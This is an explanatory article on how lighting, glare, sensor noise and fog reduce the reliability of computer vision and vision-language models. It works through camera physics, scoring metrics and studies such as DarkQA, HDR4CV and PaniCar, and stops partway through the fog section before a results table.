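# Reliability of computer vision models under real-world physical variation such as lighting, fog and camera focus

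## How does a camera turn a scene into an image, and how is a vision model's reliability measured?

Computer vision is the use of computers to extract information from images, such as whether a photograph shows a fox or a dog, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or which pixels belong to the road. Nearly all current systems do this with neural networks, which are programs that developers train by using example images to adjust many internal numbers.

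A vision model's only input is a grid of pixel values, which depend on the lighting, the air, the lens and the camera's software as well as on the objects in the scene. Fog or a lens focused at the wrong distance changes most of these values, even when a pedestrian in the scene hasn't moved. Measuring how often a model misses the pedestrian in these conditions requires some knowledge of camera physics and of what a test score counts.

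### From the light source to the pixel values

Image formation is the path from light in the scene through air, lens, sensor and in-camera processing to pixel values. *FUNDAMENTALS of Photography*, part of a draft textbook hosted at MIT, starts with light leaving the sun or a lamp and striking objects, which scatter it according to their material. Only a small part of it enters the lens. The light that leaves a surface is roughly the illumination multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. A camera records the product and cannot separate the two factors, so a white shirt in shade and a grey shirt in sun can produce the same pixel value. At this stage, the light can vary in strength, colour and illumination geometry, which is the position, direction and extent of the light sources relative to the object and the camera.

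Fog, rain, smoke and dust in the air between an object and the camera scatter some of the object's light away from the camera and scatter other light toward it, which lowers contrast. The equation for fog appears with the evidence on fog.

The lens then focuses the light from each point of the scene onto the sensor. The focus is exact at only one distance. Points nearer or farther blur into small discs, and the range of distances that still looks acceptably sharp is called the depth of field. Focus can also drift or miss, water and dirt can sit on the glass, and the lens has defects such as darker corners and coloured fringes.

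Behind the lens, the sensor counts photons, the smallest units of light, at millions of sites. Each site has a colour filter over it and measures only red, green or blue. A site can fill up, after which more light adds nothing and the pixel stays white. The sensor's dynamic range is the span from the faintest signal its electronics can distinguish to the level at which a site is full. Photographers measure it in stops, each a doubling of light. According to *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, another chapter of the textbook, a phone sensor has a range of about 10 to 12 stops and a large professional sensor about 14, while an outdoor scene with sun and shadow can exceed 20. Any single exposure of such a scene will leave some areas solid black or solid white.

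*Recap ISP, non-destructive editing* describes how the camera's image signal processor, a dedicated chip or a program, turns the sensor's output into a picture in a fraction of a second. The processor subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives even in total darkness and corrects defective pixels. It fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, reduces noise, and rescales the colour channels so that a grey object looks grey under a warm lamp. It then adjusts the tone and sharpens the image. Finally, it re-spaces the brightness values to suit human vision and compresses the file, usually as a JPEG with 8 bits per colour, whereas the raw reading had 12 to 14. Makers tune the later steps to please people, so two cameras photographing the same scene from the same spot will produce different pixel values.

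A camera automatically adjusts much of how it turns light into an image. *PPISP* (2026), a paper on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, treats everything that happens after light reaches the camera as one function with many parameters. Some of these parameters are constant, while others change through manual adjustment or the camera's automatic control.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image faults by four origins: the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing, and the later transfer of the data. Its main example is blur. Missed focus, a moving object and an overly strong noise filter all produce similar soft images. But focus blur depends on distance, motion blur depends on speed and exposure time, and the filter's smoothing is often uniform across the frame. A detector that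 handles one of these may still fail on another, so results from a test with one kind of blur may not apply to the others.

### Exposure settings

Three settings determine how bright a photograph comes out. Aperture is the width of the lens opening. Exposure time is how long the sensor collects light. Gain, which cameras label ISO, is the amplification of the signal after the sensor has collected it. *Photography and camera 101* gives the relation for the first two:

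$$\text{exposure} \propto t\left(\frac{D}{f}\right)^2$$

Here $t$ is the exposure time, $D$ the diameter of the opening and $f$ the focal length of the lens. Doubling the exposure time doubles the light, while doubling the diameter quadruples it, because the area of the opening grows with the square of its diameter. Photographers write the aperture as an f-number, $f/D$, so a small f-number means a wide opening. For example, f/2 admits four times as much light as f/4.

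Gain collects no light, so it does not appear in the formula. It brightens a dim exposure but amplifies the noise too. A longer exposure time can also cause motion blur, and a wider aperture reduces the depth of field.

Most cameras set exposure automatically, on the assumption that the average scene reflects about 18% of the light falling on it. A snowfield reflects far more, so the camera reduces the exposure and the snow comes out grey. A black cat that fills the frame comes out too light because the camera increases the exposure. The pixel values a vision model receives for an object therefore depend partly on the object's surroundings. Under the same sun, a red car will look darker against snow than against wet asphalt.

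### Photon noise

Two photographs of the same still scene, taken with the same settings, are never identical, partly because photons arrive at random. In *Image Sensing*, Nayar (2022) compares a pixel to a bucket that collects photons during the exposure time. If a pixel collects an average of three photons per exposure, it may collect three in one exposure, six in the next and none in the one after that.

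Such counts follow the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the typical fluctuation (the standard deviation) is therefore $\sqrt{N}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

With 10,000 photons, the fluctuation is 100 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, while with 100 photons the fluctuation falls to 10 and so does the ratio. Bright areas therefore look cleaner even though they fluctuate more in absolute terms. No improvement in sensors can remove this noise, because it comes from the light itself.

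The camera's electronics also add noise. Converting the collected charge into a voltage introduces read noise, which, as Nayar explains, depends on the quality of the sensor and not on the brightness of the scene. The variances of independent noise sources add, so read noise has little effect in bright areas but a considerable one in dark areas. If read noise is 5 electrons (an illustrative figure) and each photon frees one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio stays at almost exactly 100 at 10,000 photons. It falls from 10 to about 9 at 100 photons, and from about 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 photons.

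Brightening the dark image in software amplifies the noise along with the signal. Multiplying 100 photons by 100 gives a pixel value equivalent to 10,000, but the fluctuation also grows from 10 to 1,000, so the ratio is still 10. A vision model therefore loses faint detail in dim light. Two patches of cloth that differ by 5% in reflectance give 100 and 105 photons, a difference of 5 against a noise of about 10, which is too small to distinguish them from a single pixel. Brightening the image makes the cloth visible, but the patches remain just as hard to tell apart because the difference and the noise grow by the same factor. In good light the counts are 10,000 and 10,500, and the difference of 500 is about five times the noise of about 100.

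Some of the loss happens even earlier, because a pixel value cannot go below zero and anything noise would push lower is recorded as zero. In a burst of 50 frames in *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, one near-black pixel was at zero in about 44% of them, and averaging all 50 frames gave a value that was too bright. Averaging does reduce photon noise, and the mean of 100 frames has a tenth as much as a single frame. But it does so by collecting more photons over a longer time, so the scene has to stay still.

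### What the models do, and how researchers score them

In classification, the model gives the whole image one label, such as "fox". The score is accuracy, the fraction of images the model labels correctly.

In segmentation, the model labels every pixel, for example as road, sky or person. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area where the model's region and the true region overlap by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Even a small shift can lower the score considerably. Two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. Researchers compute the score for each class and usually report the mean.

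A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box (IoU) exceeds a set threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. If the operator accepts boxes with lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and its mean over all classes is called mean average precision, or mAP. Becker and colleagues, for instance, tested a detector on 5,000 everyday photographs with a version of mAP that also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. mAP is good for comparing detectors, but it does not translate directly into missed pedestrians per hour, because it averages over all confidence thresholds and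 a system in use runs at only one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use, as when a model trained on sunny Californian streets is used in a Norwegian winter. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text, so one model can name an object, count cars or judge whether a road looks icy. Testers commonly score them by the share of questions they answer correctly.

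### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy on clean images is a model's score on well-lit, sharp photographs like those in its training set. Robustness is how little that score falls when conditions change. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The terms overlap, and people often use them interchangeably. The standards do not separate them cleanly either. A draft ISO/IEC standard notes that an existing quality model treats robustness as part of reliability.

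In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues define robustness in a way that can be measured. A model is robust to a factor, such as gain, if changing that factor leaves average accuracy about the same. The comparison has to isolate the factor. High-gain photographs mostly show dim scenes, often with long exposure times, so simply comparing them with low-gain photographs would attribute the effects of all these differences to gain. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C avoid this problem by applying one computed degradation at a time to finished photographs. The drawback, as Drenkow and colleagues point out, is that several degradations tend to occur together in real images.

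Even perfect robustness would not be enough. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, offer the case of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every image. Nothing can change its output, so it is perfectly robust in the sense of stable answers, and it is useless. Their own measure of reliability is the probability that the next image in actual use leads to a wrong answer. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate $\lambda_i$ in each, and weight it by the probability $p_i$ that an input falls in that cell:

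$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i$$

The weights make up the operational profile, a description of how and where people will use the system. Ordinary test accuracy does not account for this profile. Zhao and colleagues observe that test accuracy estimates the failure rate in use only if the test images are a fair sample of that use, and that developers normally collect training data to be balanced across categories instead.

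The same sum works with coarser cells, such as clear weather and fog. In an invented example, Model 1 is right on 98% of clear images and 80% of foggy ones, while Model 2 is right on 97% of clear images and 90% of foggy ones. One camera is at an inland site where 1% of images are foggy, and another is at a harbour where 30% are.

| Invented example: share of images with a wrong answer | Inland site (1% fog) | Harbour (30% fog) |
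|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (98% right in clear air, 80% in fog) | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| Model 2 (97% right in clear air, 90% in fog) | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Model 1 loses the same 18 percentage points in fog at both sites, yet it fails more than three times as often at the harbour as inland. Model 1 is the better choice inland, but Model 2 is better at the harbour. A robustness score is not enough to choose between them without the local weather record.

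An average also doesn't show when errors occur. Zhao and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent, which is reasonable when users upload unrelated photographs, but not for a fixed camera, because fog lasts for hours. Errors at the harbour would cluster on the same few mornings, when a backup is most needed.

The harm also depends on whether the system can detect a problem. Degradation detection is a system's own check for whether its cameras can no longer see well enough, which it uses to warn someone or hand over control. In the invented example, Model 1 gets 740 of 10,000 harbour images wrong, 600 of them in fog. Suppose a check flags three quarters of the foggy images, regardless of whether the model read them correctly. It catches 450 errors and misses 290, and it also interrupts the operator for 1,800 images that the model read correctly.

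## How do the strength and direction of light change what a model recognises?

Poor lighting can mean four things. There may be too little light overall, which makes the pixel values small and noisy. The light may come from an unusual direction and put the bright and dark parts of an object in unfamiliar places. The brightest and darkest areas may differ too much in brightness for one exposure to record both. Or a strong light source may shine into the lens and spread stray light over the picture. These problems have different physical causes, so a model that works well at night may still fail when the camera faces a low sun.

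Researchers know most about how models perform at night. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, finds that existing datasets on difficult lighting focus mainly on night scenes. Much of the evidence on the direction of light comes from rendered images, which a program computes from a three-dimensional model of a scene.

### Too little light

A photograph of a dark room is darker than one of a bright room, and photon noise also makes it noisier. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) measured how much the darkness and the noise each harm vision-language models in *DarkQA*, a benchmark originally called DarkEQA.

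They took 3,911 views from 52 scanned indoor scenes and used fixed rules to generate about 9,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which room this is, whether it contains a cushion, what colour an object is, or which object is closest. They then darkened the views in five steps measured in stops, so the levels have a physical meaning, unlike the severity levels of ImageNet-C. The last column below follows from their formula, which halves the light for every stop and then applies the usual brightness curve.

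| Level | Stops darker | Light left | New value of a white pixel (255 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

At L5, the image can use only the values 0 to 15. A brick-red patch with red, green and blue values of 120, 60 and 40 drops to 7, 4 and 2, which is nearly black even before noise.

Park and colleagues made two versions of each dark image, one only darkened and one that also had simulated sensor noise. Accuracy fell on both, and fell further with the noise. Some scores at L4 and L5 were around 30 to 35%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. At L5, some models did worse than GPT-4 did when answering without any image.

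At L5, one open model, LLaVA-OneVision, missed 89% of the objects that were present but reported only 5% of those that were absent. It answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was correct for 15%, and it called 67% of the rooms living rooms when only 32% were. Failing to detect objects is a serious problem for a household robot, because the robot has no reason to slow down if the model reports an empty floor.

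Using software to brighten dark images before the model receives them raised accuracy at L4 and L5 but lowered it at L1 to L3, where the models still recognised the original images fairly well.

These tests are harsher than the conditions in most dim rooms. A camera in a dim room brightens the picture by increasing its gain or exposure time, which has side effects that the photographs in ImageNet-ES help to measure. Park and colleagues instead add the noise of an extremely dark capture and then dim the result to the chosen level. When they compared their images with real pairs of normal and dark photographs, adding simulated noise brought the noise statistics much closer to the real ones than darkening alone did (a divergence of 3.3 instead of 14.8, where 0 would be a perfect match). They did not check whether models give similar answers on the simulated and real images.

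People had more trouble with the dark images than GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, did. In a further test with free-form answers, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% in good light to 66.8% at L4, while the human score fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. This is probably because a program can use differences of one or two in pixel value, which a person can't see on a screen. A person's ability to make out an object in a dark image is therefore a poor guide to a model's.

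### Detection on real roads at night

Real night scenes contain headlights and street lamps that a darkened daytime photograph lacks. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) introduced more than 11,000 real night images of Indian traffic signs in 41 classes. Models trained on daytime images failed substantially on them, and adding the night images to the training data reliably closed the gap. Much of the failure was therefore due to distribution shift. The images contained enough information to recognise the signs, but the models had not learned what signs look like at night. Signs are a favourable case, though, because they are designed to reflect headlights back towards the driver, while a pedestrian in a dark coat reflects very little light.

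In most driving datasets, the night images show different streets and traffic from the day images, so a lower score at night doesn't isolate the effect of light. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an automated car drive the same routes by day and by night on a closed 69-acre test field. They obtained 9,538 pairs of images whose positions match to within a few centimetres, under 12 night-time lighting conditions that range from no street lamps to other vehicles with their high beams on. The comparison is clean but narrow, because they labelled only cars and the test car drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur. At night they also lowered the frame rate from 10 to 6 images a second to allow longer exposures. A car in normal traffic moves much faster and has less freedom to use long exposures.

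Far less data is available for dusk. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes a collection of 35,000 images sorted into daytime, three stages of twilight, and night. The official link no longer works, and only 50 annotated night images remain online. Dark images are also harder to label because annotators have trouble seeing the objects. Some dataset makers avoid this problem by using simulators or by darkening daytime images that are already labelled.

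An object's visibility at night also depends on its background. *NightSteps* (2026), a dataset for predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road at night, includes a poorly lit person who is clearly visible against a bright shop window. In another case, detection is interrupted when a poorly lit pedestrian passes behind a lamppost. In a third, the model wrongly predicts a crossing because the pedestrian is approaching the road quickly, an error that has little to do with the lighting. A count of night-time errors does not separate these causes, so telling them apart requires looking at individual cases.

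Some objects are easier to detect at night. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) tested a detector for the flashing blue lights of emergency vehicles. By day, detection was practically perfect up to 20 to 30 metres. At night it stayed close to 100% up to 40 to 50 metres, because a lamp contrasts more with a dark street.

### The direction of light

Moving a lamp changes the picture even if the amount of light stays the same. For a matte surface such as paper or plaster, brightness follows Lambert's cosine law:

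$$B = \rho\,E\,\max(0,\cos\theta)$$

Here $B$ is the brightness of the surface, up to a constant factor, $\rho$ is the fraction of light it reflects, and $E$ is the strength of the light on a surface that faces the lamp directly. The angle $\theta$ lies between the direction to the lamp and the surface normal, the line perpendicular to the surface. A wall that faces the lamp gets the full light, a wall turned 60° away gets half, and a wall turned more than 90° away gets none.

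In this example, a white box has one vertical edge pointing at the camera, so its left and right faces are each turned 45° to the side. A lamp moves around it at a constant distance. The table gives the brightness of each face as a share of the maximum.

| Position of the lamp | Left face | Right face |
|---|---|---|
| 40° to the left of the camera | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Beside the camera | 0.71 | 0.71 |
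| 40° to the right of the camera | 0.09 | 1.00 |

When the lamp is beside the camera, the two faces of the box are equally bright and the edge between them disappears. Moving the lamp to one side, without changing the box, makes one face about eleven times as bright as the other, and the edge becomes the strongest line in the picture.

The box also casts a shadow, which adds edges to the table that belong to no object. An object 10 cm tall casts a shadow about 6 cm long when the lamp is 60° above the horizontal, and about 27 cm long when the lamp is at 20°. If the box is glossy, it also has highlights, which are mirror-like reflections of the lamp. They slide over the surface when the lamp or the camera moves, and they can be bright enough to turn the pixels white and erase the print underneath.

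Changing the brightness of a whole image cannot reproduce the effect of moving a light. It applies the same rule to every pixel value, so two pixels that start out equal end up equal. If two faces of a box both have a brightness of 0.71, no brightness, contrast or gamma setting (gamma is the curve that re-spaces brightness values) can make one of them 1.00 and the other 0.09. These settings also cannot add a shadow to one part of a plain table without changing the rest. Developers who vary only the brightness of their training images therefore prepare a model for changes in the strength of a light, but not in its direction.

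Different lighting can be computed exactly if someone photographs the scene under each lamp separately. As Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboLight*, light from several lamps adds up:

$$I_{1+2} = I_1 + I_2$$

When two lamps light a scene, the image with both on is the sum of $I_1$ and $I_2$, the images with only one lamp on. This holds for raw sensor values but not for ordinary JPEG or PNG files, which apply a brightness curve that makes pixel values no longer proportional to the light. A single photograph doesn't contain the separate images, so researchers who want to move the light usually need special captures or a rendered scene.

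### What the rendered tests found

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a system that places three-dimensional models of objects in a virtual scene, varies the conditions, renders the result and records how a vision model classifies it. They tested ResNet-18, a small classifier that was 69.8% accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used panoramic photographs as both the background and the light source, so the lighting on each object matched its surroundings. Average accuracy in a scene called "gray pier" was a fifth of that in "factory yard".

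Each panorama changes the background as well as the light, so this difference does not show an effect of light. When Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings, the classifier did best against plain ones such as skies and fields and worst in cluttered rooms and streets. Accuracy also fell as the number of edges in the background rose. The system can simulate sunlight at different times of day, which would separate the two causes, but *3DB* gives no accuracy figures for that feature.

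The same researchers checked whether failures in rendered images also occur in photographs. They modelled a real studio, chose ten renderings of each object (five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong), and recreated them with the real objects. A phone app laid each rendering over the camera view to help them line up the object. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. If the two had been unrelated, the agreement would have been 50%, because half of the renderings were failures.

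That is good evidence that rendering can find failures caused by pose and position, but the check varied only those conditions and not the light. Agreement also tended to be lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill than for a mug or a sandal. Much of metal's appearance comes from reflections, so rendered tests may be least reliable for the objects whose appearance changes most when a lamp moves.

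Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, compared training on rendered lighting with training on simple image edits. They rendered about 100,000 views of a virtual house under ten lighting conditions each, and trained a network to match views of the same place and to group images by lighting. Adding the lighting task raised accuracy on ImageNet, a set of real photographs, from 20.2% to 21.7%. When edits to brightness, contrast, colour and gamma replaced the rendered lighting, accuracy rose only from 18.0% to 18.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

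This result is consistent with the box example, but the effect is modest. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the second comparison used a smaller version of the ImageNet task. On ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs, the lighting task made almost no difference to object recognition (28.9% against 28.7%). The geometry is certain, but Zhu and colleagues give only weak evidence of how much it matters for an ordinary classifier.

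### A test with real lamps

Jin and colleagues physically changed the direction of light by putting a robot arm in an enclosure with eight programmable lamps and curtains that blocked all other light. A control program trained on camera images under one fixed lighting setup then had to stack a red, a green and a blue cube. The reference light was purple. The researchers halved either the blue component of the light, the brightness of the lamps on the right side, or the brightness of all the lamps, and ran each case 20 times. The blue cube is stacked last, so its column also gives the success rate for the whole stack.

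| Lighting | Red cube | Green cube | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Blue component halved | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Right-side lamps halved | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| All lamps halved | 50% | 25% | 20% |

Dimming only the right side reduced the complete stacks from 14 in 20 to 2 in 20. Dimming all the lamps took away more light but did about as much harm, leaving 4 complete stacks, and the difference between 2 and 4 could easily be chance. This suggests that the direction of the light mattered as well as its strength. In most failures the gripper closed in the wrong place. The average position error for the red cube grew from 12 to 27 mm.

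This is strong evidence that moving the light can disable a system trained on only one lighting setup, but it's less informative about a classifier trained on a million varied photographs. Real photographs with controlled light directions exist for faces, and Jin and colleagues cite the Yale Face Database and a similar set from Carnegie Mellon University. The tests described above of classifiers on everyday objects all changed the light by rendering.

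### Bright and dark in one frame

Suppose a car is leaving a tunnel. A white lorry stands on the sunlit road ahead, and a second car and a worker in dark clothes are inside the tunnel. Plausible luminances, assumed for this example, are 20,000 candelas per square metre (the unit for the brightness of a surface) for the lorry, 5,000 for the road, 5 for the second car and 0.5 for the worker's clothes. The lorry is then 40,000 times as bright as the clothes, a range of about 15 stops.

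A sensor with 12 stops of dynamic range can record a brightness range of about 4,100 to 1. Changing the exposure shifts this range up or down but doesn't widen it.

| Exposure set for | Range recorded | White lorry | Sunlit road | Car in tunnel | Dark clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road outside | 5 to 20,480 | Recorded | Recorded | Barely above noise | Black |
| The tunnel | 0.25 to 1,024 | White | White | Recorded | Recorded |
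| A compromise | 1.25 to 5,120 | White | Just recorded | Recorded | Black |

Any exposure setting loses some detail. If the exposure is set for the tunnel, the road clips, meaning that its pixels reach the maximum value. The white lane markings are brighter than the road but can't exceed that value, so they can't be told apart from it. Darkening the image afterwards doesn't recover them, because it turns the road and the markings the same grey. If the exposure is set for the road, the worker and the dark tunnel around them both fall to the minimum value, so the worker disappears.

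Even with a better sensor, saving the image can leave little difference between dark objects. Suppose the sensor covers 16 stops and the camera saves an ordinary 8-bit image. With the usual brightness curve, the car in the tunnel gets a value of about 6 out of 255, and a wall half as bright gets about 4. The model therefore receives a difference of only two steps, although the sensor recorded the car as twice as bright as the wall.

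Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *HDR4CV*, built scenes like this in the laboratory with cardboard cut-outs and 1:24 scale model vehicles. They photographed each scene under even light, night light, high-contrast light and glare. A motorised slider moved the camera through 100 positions, and the researchers went through all the lighting conditions at each position before moving the camera to the next. This isolates the effect of light about as well as a physical capture can, except for glare in the faces scene, where they also changed the lens and the distance and took a separate reference.

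The study compared the area each detector marked under difficult light with the area it marked under even light, rather than with hand-made labels. The score was the overlap (IoU) between the two areas, where 1 means that the light made no difference. HOG, MMOD and SSD are face detectors, and YOLOv3 is a general object detector.

| Detector and scene | Night | High contrast | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
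| HOG, faces | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| MMOD, faces | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| SSD, faces | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| YOLOv3, faces | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| YOLOv3, tunnel | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| YOLOv3, street, camera moving along it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| YOLOv3, street, camera moving diagonally | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The face detectors performed very badly in high contrast. A spotlight lit one of the six faces, and an exposure that suited that face left the other five too dark. MMOD scored 0.93 at night but 0.16 in the spotlit scene, so a detector that does well in low light can still do badly in high contrast.

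The tunnel result is more surprising because YOLOv3 did worse at night than in high contrast. In the high-contrast version, it missed dark objects such as the bus and the truck. But the score combines the areas of all the boxes, so missing a small object in shadow lowers the score only slightly if the model still detects the large, bright ones, even though the small object may be the one that matters to a driver.

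Hanji and colleagues also replaced the usual brightness curve with curves that keep more detail in dark areas. These helped in high contrast but made object detection worse at night and in glare, where the important objects were bright. With a logarithmic curve, two of the face detectors found no faces at all under high contrast or glare. The best curve therefore depends on the scene. These detectors date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to current models, but the clipping in these images is the same for any model that receives them.

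### Glare

The glass surfaces in a lens reflect a little of the incoming light, and dust, scratches and small defects scatter some more. This stray light is normally too faint to matter, but when the sun or a headlight shines into the lens, it can be brighter than the rest of the scene. Some of it spreads over the sensor, which brightens the whole image and lowers the contrast. Some of it forms lens flare, the spots and streaks that come from reflections between the glass surfaces. A light source can cause flare even when it's just outside the frame.

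The veil adds the same amount of light to dark and bright areas. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian at night collects 200 photons and a pixel on the background collects 400, so the background is twice as bright. A veil of 2,000 photons raises these to 2,200 and 2,400, and the background is then only 9% brighter. Software can subtract the veil but not its photon noise, so the 200-photon difference falls from 10 times the noise to about 4 times. Changing the exposure would help in the tunnel, but it doesn't help here because it scales the veil along with the rest of the light.

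In *HDR4CV*, glare harmed detection most when objects were close to the bright source. None of the three face detectors found the faces directly under the lamp, while YOLOv3 scored about 0.9 in the tunnel and street scenes, where objects were farther from the bright source.

Sun glare has contributed to crashes of driver-assistance systems, but the more detailed measurements here are of flashing emergency lights. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) parked a white Honda with red and blue flashing lights in front of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They recorded 30 seconds of video with the Tesla's front camera, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second, and ran four standard detectors on it. With the lights off, the detectors detected the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, their confidence fluctuated with the flashes and dropped below 0.4 for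 YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. SSD's confidence was 0.03 in one reading, compared with 0.98 with the lights off.

A system that ignores detections below a confidence of, say, 0.5 would repeatedly lose the car. The effect appeared in footage from seven commercial cameras, mainly in the dark. This fits the explanation that the lamps cast a veil of light over the image, since by day the car is far brighter and the same lamps add little by comparison. The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the experiment doesn't establish what a Tesla would do.

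Blue emergency lights were easier to detect at night than by day, while the car carrying them became harder to detect in the *PaniCar* video. A system that looks only for cars loses the vehicle when its lights are most visible. Feldman and colleagues found that object trackers, which follow an object from frame to frame, didn't solve the problem. Existing programs for removing flare made the images look cleaner but didn't improve detection significantly, and they were too slow to use while driving.

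## What does fog do to an image, and at what visibility do models fail?

Fog consists of tiny water droplets in the air near the ground. Like glare, it adds unwanted light across the image, but the effect increases with distance. A car 10 metres away may look almost normal while one 100 metres away is invisible. Fog is easier to test than most other conditions because its strength has a physical measure, visibility, which is the distance in metres at which a black object's contrast against the fog falls to 2%.

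### The equation for fog

Consider a thin layer of fog between an object and the camera. Its droplets scatter a small fraction of the object's light out of the line of sight. This fraction is $\beta$ times the thickness of the layer in metres, where $\beta$, the attenuation coefficient, is larger in thicker fog. Each further layer removes the same fraction of whatever light remains, so the light falls exponentially with the distance $z$ to the object:

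$$t = e^{-\beta z}$$

Here $t$ is the transmission, the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera without being scattered or absorbed.

The droplets also scatter daylight toward the camera. A layer at distance $s$ adds light in proportion to $\beta$, and the fog in front of it dims this light by $e^{-\beta s}$. Adding up all the layers between the camera and the object gives $L(1-t)$, where $L$ is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The camera therefore receives

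$$I = J\,t + L\,(1-t)$$

where $J$ is the light that would arrive from the object in clear air. This is the Koschmieder model, named after a German meteorologist.

For a black object, $J$ is zero and the contrast against the fog, $(L-I)/L$, equals $t$. Setting $t$ to 2% gives the visibility:

$$V = \frac{\ln 50}{\beta} = \frac{3.912}{\beta}$$

Suppose the visibility is 100 m, so $\beta$ is about 0.039 per metre, and a person in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall. On a scale where the fog light is 100, the coat has a brightness of 10 in clear air and the wall 60. The last column gives the difference between coat and wall divided by the photon noise of a wall pixel, assuming that a brightness of 100 corresponds to 10,000 photons per pixel.

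| Distance | Transmission | Coat | Wall | Difference | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 10 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| 25 m | 38% | 66 | 85 | 19 | 20 |
| 50 m | 14% | 87 | 94 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 m | 2% | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |

The coat becomes brighter with distance, and the difference in brightness between it and the wall shrinks in proportion to the transmission. At 100 m, that difference is no larger than the noise in a single pixel.

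Given the distance of every pixel and the brightness of the fog, software can reverse the equation by subtracting the fog light and dividing the rest by $t$. Like brightening a dark image, this amplifies the noise as much as the signal, so the coat regains its dark colour but is no easier to tell from the wall.

Combining the two formulas gives $t = 0.02^{\,z/V}$. Fading depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so an object at 10 m in 40 m visibility fades as much as one at 100 m in 400 m visibility. The visibility at which a model fails therefore means little without the distance to the objects.

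### What the equation leaves out

The simple form of the model holds only if the fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog is often patchy. A bank of fog 40 m ahead can hide everything behind it and leave the nearer road clear, so no single value of $\beta$ describes the whole scene.

The fog model also treats the fog light as the same across the whole image. This is generally valid only by day, according to *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017). At night, droplets in front of a car scatter light from its headlights back into the camera, and each street lamp has its own halo. The fog model also leaves out droplets on the lens or windscreen, which blur or hide fixed parts of the frame, whatever the distance of the objects behind them. It also ignores light that droplets deflect only slightly, which still reaches the camera and softens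 edges.

When Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to photographs of streets, the sunny ones did not look foggy because their hard shadows remained. Real fog scatters sunlight before it reaches the ground. For their best set, they kept only 550 of 3,475 finely labelled photographs, requiring an overcast sky and a correct automatic estimate of the fog's brightness.

### Five vision-language models from 250 m to 2 m

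Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used the Koschmieder model to measure where vision-language models begin to fail. They took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, choosing ones with a vehicle or other outdoor object so that fog would be plausible. A separate program estimated the distance of every pixel. They then added fog at eight visibilities, halving from 250 m down to 1.95 m. After adding the fog, they drew a red box around one object, so that the box stayed visible, and asked the models what was inside it. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

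The five models tested were open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the visibility at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its level on clear images to chance.

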